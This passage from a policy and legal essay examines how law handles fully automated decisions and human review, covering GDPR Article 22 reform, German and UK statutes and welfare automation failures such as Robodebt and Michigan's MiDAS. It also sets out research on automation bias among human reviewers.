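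Barczentewicz also objects that the draft tells the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, to specify criteria for decisions under Article 22. This objection is weak because Article 70 of the GDPR already gives the Board that task, and the draft mainly updates a cross-reference. But his more general worry, that a vague text leaves regulators to decide what it means, applies to recital 38.

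The governments did not treat Article 22 as a priority. When some of them complained in June that the draft simplified too little, the Presidency replied with a list of seventeen simplifications to the rules on data protection and cookies, but the list did not include the clarification about contracts. Business groups were unhappy with the Council's overall direction. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, said the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

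The Council's staff prepared a negotiating mandate for a meeting of the governments' ambassadors on 26 June, but the governments did not agree on one until 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany's reported objections were about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* summarises the mandate's main changes, on personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention Article 22. The June wording is therefore the best guide to what the governments want from the contract exception, though they may have changed it before October.

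The European Parliament is due to take a position in February 2027. Two committees share the work, led by Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats. Barczentewicz describes Kaljurand as openly sceptical of the package. If Parliament prefers the present Article 22, the negotiators may give up recital 38 in exchange for something the governments care about more. If Parliament prefers the Commission's version, the clause on human alternatives could return to the article.

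## When a statute permits full automation

People's right to a welfare benefit comes from legislation rather than a contract, so welfare agencies can rarely use the GDPR's contract exception. Consent is hardly free when refusing it means going without an income. Agencies therefore tend to rely on Article 22(2)(b), which permits automated decisions when a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards.

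The word "necessary" does not appear in this exception. A lender that uses the contract exception must explain, at least under present law, why an officer could not read its refusals, whereas an agency with a suitable statute need only cite it. Legislatures have attached very different conditions to this permission.

### What the CJEU expects of the statute

The only German provision that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG). It let businesses use a score when deciding about a contract if a recognised statistical method showed that the underlying data were relevant and the data did not consist only of addresses. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because section 31 covered the use of a score but not its calculation. If calculating the score is itself a decision, a rule about how banks may use the score does not authorise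 it. The CJEU left this point to the Wiesbaden court but set limits for every law of this kind.

Besides a right to human intervention, the law has to require appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. The controller also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6 for processing data. A private credit agency will often rely on its legitimate interests, but it can do so only if the affected person's interests do not override them. The Court held in paragraph 70 that a national legislature cannot definitively prescribe the result of weighing these interests.

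Suppose a statute let agencies count any unpaid bill against a person for three years. That may be fair to most debtors, but a woman whose violent former partner ran up the bill in her name has an unusually strong interest in getting it removed, and under a fixed rule nobody could take that into account. The Court cited its 2016 ruling in *Breyer*, which concerned a German law that was too rigid in the other direction because it stopped website operators from keeping visitors' data even when they had a good reason.

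Legislatures have more freedom with welfare agencies, whose usual legal grounds are a legal obligation or a task in the public interest. Article 6(3) lets member states write more detailed rules for both. But both grounds require the processing to be necessary, so a refused claimant could argue that full automation is not, because the agency could do its job with staff reading the refusals. The agency would reply that it has to process her income data whoever decides. The Court did not address this argument in SCHUFA, and it is unclear who would win.

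### The replacement for section 31

On 20 November 2026, a new section 37a of the BDSG replaced section 31. The German government had first proposed section 37a in the previous parliament in response to SCHUFA, according to the bill in the Bundestag's records. The present Bundestag passed it on 17 April 2026, and the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), published the final text a month later.

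Section 37a covers both creating and using a score, which closes the gap that troubled the Wiesbaden court. It prohibits scoring children and calculating scores from sensitive data, age, sex, name, address, social media use or payments into and out of bank accounts. On request, whoever creates a score must disclose the data and criteria used, the weight of the most influential criteria, how informative the score is and who received it. People can also contest a decision based on the score and insist on a "decision by a natural person". This is a stronger requirement than the "human intervention" in Article 22(3), since an employee who only passes on a complaint has arguably intervened without deciding anything.

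The Bundestag legal affairs committee's report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), explains that section 37a is not itself a legal ground for processing data. Credit agencies still need one under Article 6, so the legislature has not settled the balance in their favour.

Industry complains that the balance is tilted against it. The digital industry association Bitkom argued in its lobby register entry *Änderungen am Entwurf eines ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatengesetzes* (2024) that an early draft clearly exceeded the powers that Article 22(2)(b) gives a legislature. The credit agency CRIF, in its entry *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), described parts of the draft as contrary to EU law. Bitkom (2026) later objected above all to the absolute ban on address and account data, which it considered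 a danger to established fraud prevention methods.

*Breyer* lends this complaint some support, because a flat ban leaves no room for individual circumstances either. But Article 22(2)(b) obliges the legislature to provide safeguards, and keeping addresses out of scores is a plausible one, since it stops agencies from treating people as bad risks because of their neighbours. The committee also points out that section 37a does not cover address matching for fraud detection, so online shops can continue it. The opposition party AfD objected that section 37a leaves the consent exception unchanged, so borrowers may agree to the use of excluded data in return for better terms.

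The committee's report also contains an official estimate of what human review will cost. It assumes that people ask for their credit data eight million times a year, that 5 per cent of them get a report that is not positive, and that 5 per cent of those challenge it. At 15 minutes each and 34 euros an hour, the resulting 20,000 challenges would cost the industry 170,000 euros a year and take roughly the working time of three people. The report describes the number of challenges as a very rough guess, and the 15 minutes include collecting data and drafting a reply, which leaves little time to think about the case. But even if four times as many people complained and each case took an hour, the cost would be only about 2.7 million euros, spread over a dozen or so companies.

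Section 30(6) of the same act, the BDSG, gives applicants for consumer loans the right to ask the lender to have a person step in whenever the credit check *involves* automated processing, even if an officer made the final decision. The lender must explain the check, hear the applicant's view, and review both the check and the decision. It must also tell applicants about this right when it refuses them.

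### Decisions without discretion

German public authorities have had a general rule on full automation since 1 January 2017, as Ludwigs and Velling note. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do, for example whether to make a hardship payment. It has a margin of judgement when the courts largely accept its assessment of whether a standard is met, such as a candidate's suitability for a post.

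This rule is appealing because an official has nothing to choose when the law allows only one correct answer. It also fits Green's view that software can reasonably apply fixed rules. However, the correct answer may be hard to find.

Suppose a benefit pays a household 900 euros a month, less half of any household income above 1,200 euros. A claimant earns 1,000 euros and shares her flat with a man who earns 1,600. If he is her lodger, she receives the full 900 euros. If he is her partner, their joint income is 1,400 euros above the threshold and the benefit falls to 200 euros.

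The formula is mechanical, but somebody has to determine whether the two people are a couple, and a register can show only that they share an address. An official might ask who pays for the food and whether they have a joint account. The authority has no discretion on this question, and probably no margin of judgement in the German sense either, because a court could decide it afresh. Read literally, the no-discretion rule therefore does not prevent the automation of a decision that depends on weighing evidence.

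Income causes a similar problem. A tax record may show that a claimant earned 24,000 euros last year, an average of 2,000 a month. If she earned all of it before losing her job in June, she had no earnings in the autumn, and software that relied on the average would assess her claim incorrectly. Australia's Robodebt scheme made this kind of error on a large scale.

An agency deciding whether to automate a claim would do better to consider the facts as well as the rule. It could automate the claim when the formula is fixed and nobody disputes the inputs, and pass the claim to staff when records conflict or the claimant contradicts them. If 10,000 of 100,000 claims a year were disputed and each disputed claim took an hour to review, the agency would need about six full-time officials to review them.

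German social law already comes close to this. Most benefits fall under section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, not section 35a. Section 31a allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss. Its weakness is that the authority itself decides, perhaps using software, whether there is such a reason.

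### Automatic grants, human refusals

A legislature can also treat grants and refusals differently, roughly as Austria does with its family allowance. Since 2015, the tax office has used data from public registers to pay the allowance to many parents after a birth without an application. Software can start a payment, but unclear cases go to staff. If the registers lack necessary information, the office asks the parents for it.

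The Austrian government wants to add such "no-stop" procedures to general administrative law. A ministerial draft on Parliament's website presents them as part of a citizen-friendly, modern and efficient administration. But the draft would separately allow fully automated written decisions, including under the act on administrative penalties, so automation would not be limited to decisions that people welcome.

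A grants-only rule also needs to define "grant" carefully. Paying 200 euros to the claimant with the lodger is formally a grant, yet it costs her 700 euros a month. A sensible statute would let software award the full amount and send anything less to staff. The agency would then have to check a sample of its payments, since claimants who receive too much are unlikely to complain.

### The United Kingdom and California

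Since 5 February 2026, UK law has let controllers make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement and without needing an exception. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced, allow this but require controllers to tell people about the decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result.

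Stricter conditions apply if a decision relies even partly on sensitive data. The controller needs either explicit consent or reasons of substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also be authorised by law or necessary for a contract. A British agency could therefore refuse an income-based benefit automatically and offer the safeguards afterwards, but it would need a firmer legal basis to refuse a disability benefit automatically, because that decision uses health data.

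Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, subject to Parliament's approval. They could use this power to exclude nominal review, or to declare that a very light check is enough.

Under the Act's separate rules for law enforcement, a decision counts as significant only if its effect is adverse. Police may sometimes withhold the safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. In one respect this is better protection than a benefit claimant gets, because the person affected does not have to ask for the reconsideration.

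California's rules apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses, not to welfare agencies. National Law Review lists lending, housing, education, employment and health care among the decisions they cover. The rules apply to technology that makes these decisions without human involvement, according to Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025). Human involvement requires someone with authority to make or change the decision based on their own analysis, as Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* explains.

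Under the CPPA's rules, a business must normally let people opt out of automated decision-making and tell them how it will decide instead. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments* gives purely human review as an example. But according to National Law Review, the business need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The rules also make exceptions for fraud prevention and, under certain conditions, hiring.

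Most businesses will probably prefer appeals to opt-outs. If 5 per cent of the one million loan applicants in the earlier example opted out, officers would decide 50,000 applications, most of which the software would have approved. If a tenth of the 200,000 refused applicants appealed, officers would review only 20,000. Appeals also suit many applicants, because they cannot know when they apply whether the software will misjudge them, but the drawback is that a refusal takes effect before an officer reviews it.

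| Law | What takes the place of necessity | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22(2)(b) GDPR, as read in SCHUFA | A law with suitable safeguards | Intervention on request |
| Section 37a BDSG | Limits on the data and proof of their relevance | A decision by a person, on request |
| Section 35a VwVfG | Permission in another law, and no discretion or margin of judgement | None in the section itself |
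| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Safeguards, with stricter conditions for sensitive data | Intervention on request |
| California | Notice, and a right to opt out or appeal | A human process or a human appeal |

### Is permission enough?

The best argument for these laws is that they are clear. In the Bundestag's committee, the governing CDU/CSU said the new scoring rules would give more legal certainty, particularly to banks. A bank can check for itself whether a score uses addresses more easily than it can decide what a word like "workable" means. Legislation can also speed up public services, which is one reason for the Austrian draft.

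Elected politicians also choose the conditions in public. Germany's Greens voted against the consumer credit bill but described section 37a as important and overdue. A company that writes automation into its own terms cannot claim that kind of support.

The main objection is that nobody has to show a need for automation without a reviewer. Keystone Law observes in *Digital explainer what did the UK mean by smart data use* that businesses lobbied on automated decisions for some time, often without realising that these were already legal and required human oversight only in some circumstances. If that is right, the lobbying was poor evidence that businesses needed a new law.

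The objection is stronger for welfare because a claimant cannot take her claim to a competing agency. A parliament can authorise automation without asking how many refusals staff could read, and the agency then has little reason to ask. The authorisation may also outlast the software members had in mind when they voted, and cover a less accurate replacement.

A legislature could keep the clarity of a statutory permission and still examine necessity by requiring evidence before it votes. The agency would report how many claims it expects to refuse, what it would cost to have staff read those refusals, and how many refusals in a random sample were wrong. The statute could then limit the permission to the system the agency had tested, so the agency would need new figures whenever it replaced the software.

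## What happened when welfare agencies removed human review or made it nominal

Australia's government approved the debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt in 2015 without figures of this kind. Glenn (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the department running the scheme never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low. Inquiries, auditors and courts have since documented what went wrong there and in similar systems in Michigan, Poland and the Netherlands. Staff had a different role in each system, so comparing them can separate the harm a reviewer could have prevented from the harm caused by the rules the reviewer had to apply.

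### Why Australia automated its debt checks

The Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefits programme, compared the earnings people had declared with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. Glenn writes that this produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so riskiest, because manual checks cost too much. With an online system, the department expected to make about 783,000 checks in 2016–17.

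A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), the government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. The Commission doubted the reasoning behind this estimate because a discrepancy does not necessarily mean that anyone was overpaid, and the 20,000 files that staff had already checked each year had probably yielded most of the money.

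Before Robodebt, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. Officers could spread annual income evenly over a period only after trying every other way of finding the real figures.

Under Robodebt, software sent the letters and calculated the debts, and the department stopped asking employers for records. People had to disprove any income discrepancy themselves, online. Staff designing the letters left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would not ring. If someone did not reply or gave too little detail, the software averaged their income and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

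### How averaging created a debt

Suppose a woman earns 2,600 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. Her income for the year is 33,800 dollars, which averages 1,300 dollars a fortnight, although she never earned that amount in any fortnight.

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and stops once a person's income reaches 1,000 dollars.

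| Per fortnight | In work | On benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,600 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $0 | $0 |

She reported everything correctly and received what the law allowed. But averaging makes her look too well off to claim, so the software calculates that she owes 13 payments of 500 dollars, or 6,500 dollars. With the penalty, the demand comes to 7,150 dollars.

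The errors in her averaged income do not cancel out over the year. Averaging understates her income for the months she had a job, but she claimed nothing then, so she gains nothing from it. Someone with uneven earnings who claimed all year might gain, and Glenn found that some people did. But the benefit exists largely for people whose income has just fallen. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, points out that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

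Averaging was also illegal, because Australian law bases entitlement on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. The social services department's lawyers had raised this problem in 2014, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging.

### Why people did not correct the figures

Many people did not know there was anything to correct. The first letters asked them to "confirm" their income information, and the annual total was often right. Glenn describes a security guard, Mr S, who accepted the total online without realising that the software would spread it over his whole period of employment. He received a demand for 3,777 dollars, which the department reduced to zero after he asked for a reassessment.

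Others never saw a letter because the department had sent it to an address they had left years before. In a 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of people made contact after the first letter, so the department had good reason to expect that most would not provide the missing details. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

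The demand for evidence was unreasonable even for people who understood it. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, but was now asking about earnings from up to five years earlier. Some employers had closed. Unlike claimants, the department had the legal power to demand payroll records, so moving the burden of proof onto claimants made it less likely that anyone would find the right figure.

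About 20 per cent of the people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing. Glenn thought newspapers were wrong to call this an error rate, because the old manual process had cleared a similar proportion. He was right that asking someone to explain a discrepancy is different from wrongly accusing them. But the figure leaves out everyone who did not reply and whose averaged debt nobody checked.

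### When Australian staff looked at the file

A proper check could greatly reduce a debt. In six of the complaints Glenn describes, reassessment reduced the combined debts from about 20,600 dollars to about 1,700. Those six people had persisted long enough to reach the Ombudsman, so their cases are weak evidence about the average debt. But they suggest that an officer with payslips could correct errors of this kind without special knowledge of the software.

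Some reviews were much worse. Ms D asked online for a reassessment and says she learned by text message at 2 a.m. the next day that the decision stood. Eleven days after her request, a specialist used her payslips to cut the debt from $2,203 to $332.

Ms H had left her job in November 2010, but the software averaged her pay over the full year. She uploaded bank statements and an employment contract. A compliance officer had this evidence but still wrongly decided that she had worked there all year, and a debt collector demanded $5,875. The department eventually reduced this debt to zero too.

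Robodebt also began with human staff. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, they manually handled 100,000 discrepancies using the approach that the software would later automate. Anyone who responded spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation, which was an advantage over the website. But if someone did not respond, the officer used the tax office's figures to raise a debt, as the software later would. Officers did little to prevent this error because it was in their instructions.

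### How Robodebt ended

In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files its staff had previously investigated in a year. By Christmas newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and complaints led to Glenn's investigation. His report of April 2017 criticised the letters, the website and the burden on claimants, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

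The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee in 2015. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred.

Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those claimants' cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The department did not ask the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, until two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019.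 The Solicitor-General confirmed that averaging was not enough, and in November the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million of it, according to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government refunded the money and in 2021 settled a class action for a further 112 million. Documents that the Royal Commission made public led to a second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026. It provides up to 475 million dollars in compensation and also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

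People who had money taken from them can choose a fixed payment of 1,750 dollars or have their losses assessed individually. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of the individually assessed payments, more than eight years after the averaging stopped.

Automation also failed to deliver the savings the department had sought by removing people from the process. The Commission found that the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

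The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and published business rules. It also suggested a body to audit such systems, but did not ask for a person to check every decision. Publishing the rules would probably have helped most in this case, because any welfare lawyer who read them would have seen the income averaging.

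### Michigan's two error rates

The US state of Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to process unemployment insurance. The system's aims were to make the unemployment agency more efficient, reduce fraud and raise revenue (University of Michigan, 2024). The state laid off many of the staff who had done the processing.

MiDAS treated any discrepancy in a claim, however small, as possible fraud and gave the person ten days to respond, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Like Robodebt, it averaged income, which created discrepancies that were not in the claimant's own records. MiDAS went further than Robodebt by using these discrepancies to determine that people had lied to get money, not just that they owed it.

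Between late 2013 and mid-2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed 22,427 of the cases in which the computer had made the finding alone, and found that 93 per cent of those findings were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

The second group contained about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but that had what the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) calls "some level of staff involvement". By May 2017 the agency had reviewed about half of these cases and reversed 44 per cent of those, according to the Associated Press (2017). That is roughly 6,000 findings of fraud that the agency reversed even though an employee had been involved.

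The two figures count only cases that ended in a finding of fraud and leave out any that staff had dropped, so they cannot show that staff halved the error rate.

Suppose the computer flags 1,000 people, of whom 930 are innocent. Staff clear 875 of the innocent people and none of the guilty ones, which leaves 125 findings of fraud, of which 55, or 44 per cent, are wrong. The staff have caught 94 per cent of the computer's errors. If the agency instead sent them cases in which the computer was wrong only 44 per cent of the time, and they approved everything, the published figure would be the same even though they had corrected no errors.

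The truth could lie anywhere between these two, or staff could even have added errors of their own. To find out, the agency would have had to record what the computer proposed in each case, what the employee decided, and why. Whatever the explanation, an employee's involvement gave people in the second group little assurance that the fraud accusations against them were correct.

The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015 and said that trained staff now made them. The following May, Michigan Public (2016) reported that a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, disputed this, saying that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases".

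The errors became public because people appealed, the state auditor examined the agency, and Congressman Sander Levin pressed for a review. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8 per cent of appeals upheld the fraud finding. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so this figure alone would not have proved that most findings were wrong. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly of the accusation, so some could not appeal in time.

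After completing its reviews, the state began refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency. A separate $20 million settlement followed in 2024, almost nine years after the automatic findings stopped.

Michigan has since turned to software again, this time to check applications for food aid. News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* reports that an official told legislators staff could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand. The new AI tool, the official said, could scan every case before payment and direct staff to those most likely to contain an error. This arrangement is better than MiDAS if staff really do decide the flagged cases. But the federal error rate that the state wants to reduce does not count wrongly rejected applicants. Staff who focus on the cases the tool flags may therefore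 spend their time looking for overpayments and miss people who were wrongly denied aid.

### Poland's employment offices

Poland's labour ministry introduced a profiling system in 2014 to help employment offices ration their support. A clerk asked each unemployed person a set of questions and entered the answers, and the software assigned one of three profiles. People in the third profile, who were rated furthest from finding work, could get very few kinds of help, so someone given an unsuitable profile could miss out on a training course or a job placement.

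The clerk met every jobseeker and could change the profile. This was formally a prior review, and the reviewer had access to unusually good information because they could ask the jobseeker another question. Yet clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

The clerks' working conditions are better evidence that the reviews were nominal than the low number, which does not prove it alone. Clerks had large caseloads and little time for each interview, and some worried that supervisors would ask them to justify a change. Some also thought the result was more objective than their own opinion, a tendency that experiments have examined in detail.

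Jobseekers in Poland had no effective way to contest a profile or learn how the software had scored their answers. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify what data the profiling could use. The government abandoned the system the following year. The ruling was about legal authority, so it did not settle how many profiles were wrong.

A competent clerk could have corrected many individual mistakes, given enough time and a manager who did not treat every change as a problem. But no clerk could change the policy, which gave almost no help even to people who were correctly placed in the third profile.

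### Human officials in the Dutch benefits scandal

Officials did much of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which is often described as a failure of an algorithm. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards their childcare costs and checked later whether they had been entitled to it. In 2013, a political outcry over cases of organised benefit fraud put the authority under pressure to be much stricter.

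The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should examine. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they were not told why an application had received a high score. A reviewer who knows that an application was flagged but not why is likely to read an ordinary gap in the paperwork as confirmation that something is wrong.

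Officials also acted without the model. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to its customers as a group. In one case they cut off more than 200 families before finding out whether each had done anything wrong. Parents sent in documents, sometimes repeatedly, but officials did not tell them what was missing.

The recovery rule then turned small shortfalls into ruinous debts. Suppose a family's childcare costs 10,000 euros a year, with 9,000 covered by the benefit and 1,000 owed by the parents, who can prove they paid only 700 of their share. Under a proportionate rule, the benefit would cover 90 per cent of the 9,700 euros of proven payments, and the parents would repay 270 euros. The tax authority instead reclaimed the whole 9,000. It could also refuse a payment plan to parents it considered seriously at fault.

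The authority believed the law required this all-or-nothing approach, and the country's highest administrative court agreed for years, until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice and criticised the government, parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it 2.75 million euros in 2021.

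Fully automating these decisions would hardly have been an improvement, since software would have applied the same recovery rule, though it might have treated parents more consistently than investigators who had already decided that a whole group was suspect. Hundreds of officials handled the files, yet the injustice went on for years, which is a problem for anyone who proposes human review as the remedy for a bad system.

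In 2017 an in-house lawyer advised that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and she had no authority to correct the error she had recognised.

### Which errors a reviewer could have stopped

The four systems had several faults in common, but a reviewer would not have been equally useful against all of them.

| System | Wrong or harsh rule | What was wrong with the review | Who had to prove the facts | What a competent reviewer could have stopped |
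|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged income stood in for actual income | Usually missing | Claimants, for earnings up to several years old | False debts, if free to obtain payroll records and reject averaging |
| MiDAS | A discrepancy suggested fraud | Missing in one group, of unknown quality in the other | Claimants, within ten days | Most fraud findings that rested only on a mismatch |
| Polish profiling | The third profile brought very little help | Largely nominal | Jobseekers had no effective way to contest a profile | Wrong profiles, but not the lack of help |
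| Dutch childcare benefits | A small shortfall cost the whole benefit | Present, but often hostile or poorly informed | Parents, often without knowing what was missing | Unfounded suspicions, but not the recovery rule |

In Australia, what reviewers were told to check mattered as much as having reviewers at all. Even thousands of officers would have approved almost every false debt if their job had been to confirm that the software had divided annual income by 26 correctly. Under the old procedure, an officer would have asked the employer for the payroll records.

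The department could not realistically have checked all 783,000 planned cases this way. At an assumed two hours each, that would have taken about 950 full-time staff a year. But it could have investigated only as many cases as it had staff for, as it had before. Some overpayments would have gone unrecovered, but recovering an old overpayment is much less urgent than paying a benefit to someone who has no money for food. High case volume is therefore a weaker reason to remove human review here than in the earlier example of emergency payments.

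The rules themselves needed a different kind of check. A lawyer reviewing Robodebt's design could have stopped every averaged debt at once, and lawyers did warn the government before the scheme began. Green argues that requiring human oversight can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate and shift the blame onto junior staff. These cases largely support his argument, but the Australian reassessments show that individual review still has value, because an officer with a payslip could correct in an afternoon an error that the claimant had been unable to resolve in months.

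### Amsterdam tests its software first

Amsterdam took a more cautious approach with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed further investigation. The city hoped it would pick out doubtful applications more accurately and fairly than caseworkers did. The model used 15 characteristics, which did not include nationality, gender or age. A caseworker would investigate any application it flagged, so the model could not refuse anyone by itself.

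MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in June 2025. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though nationality was not an input. The developers reweighted the training data to correct this. The city then tested the model on real applications in 2023, alongside its ordinary process.

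The correction failed in the pilot, where the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on, partly because it thought the city was treating poor people as suspects. The city ended the project that November.

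The pilot does not prove that caseworkers select applications fairly. The model was trained on earlier investigations they had chosen, so some of its bias may have come from them, and their methods stayed in place after the project ended. But the city had set a standard for the software, compared it with the staff it was meant to assist, and ended the project when the software fell short. The city discovered the shortfall in a pilot that lasted months, before relying on the model for every applicant.

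## What experiments show about human reviewers

The Michigan and Polish records don't show how many of the software's mistakes staff noticed, because neither government recorded the right answer in each case. Researchers avoid this problem by giving reviewers some recommendations already known to be wrong and counting how many they correct. They can also count how often reviewers override a correct one. Both counts matter, because a reviewer who overrides everything will catch every mistake but do a great deal of harm by rejecting the correct recommendations too.

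### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Much of the early research on automation bias, or undue deference to software, came from aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid.

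Psychologists call it an omission error when a person fails to act because the software gives no alert, and a commission error when someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. A loan officer makes an omission error if they never check whether a debt belongs to somebody else because the lending software didn't flag it. They make a commission error if they sign the refusal the software recommends when the applicant's proof is already on file. Green cites the example of London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct at three times the true rate.

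People also pay less attention when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading loan files is a different task, but the problem is likely to be similar. If software gets 2 per cent of its refusals wrong and an officer reads 30 refusals a day, the officer will see a mistake about three times a week. More accurate software would make mistakes rarer, and officers would probably miss a larger share of them.

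A displayed answer also pulls people's own estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 by spinning a wheel of fortune and then asking people what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A credit score, unlike the wheel, contains real information, so a loan officer ought to give it some weight. This makes it hard to say when the score has too much influence.

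Disagreeing with the software can also create work and risk for the reviewer. Green notes that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, and Polish employment clerks worried about having to explain their changes. A loan officer who approves an applicant against the software's advice will have to answer for it if the borrower defaults, but probably nobody will find out if the officer confirms a wrongful refusal.

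### Dutch participants who ignored the score

Reviewers don't always defer to software, even though these are good reasons to expect them to. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score always had a good or mixed written assessment, while one of the others had a bad one. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

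| Participants | Followed the algorithm's lowest score | Followed the consultants' lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment instead. The citizens trusted the algorithm about as much as they trusted the consultants, and the civil servants trusted it less. The civil servants answered weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

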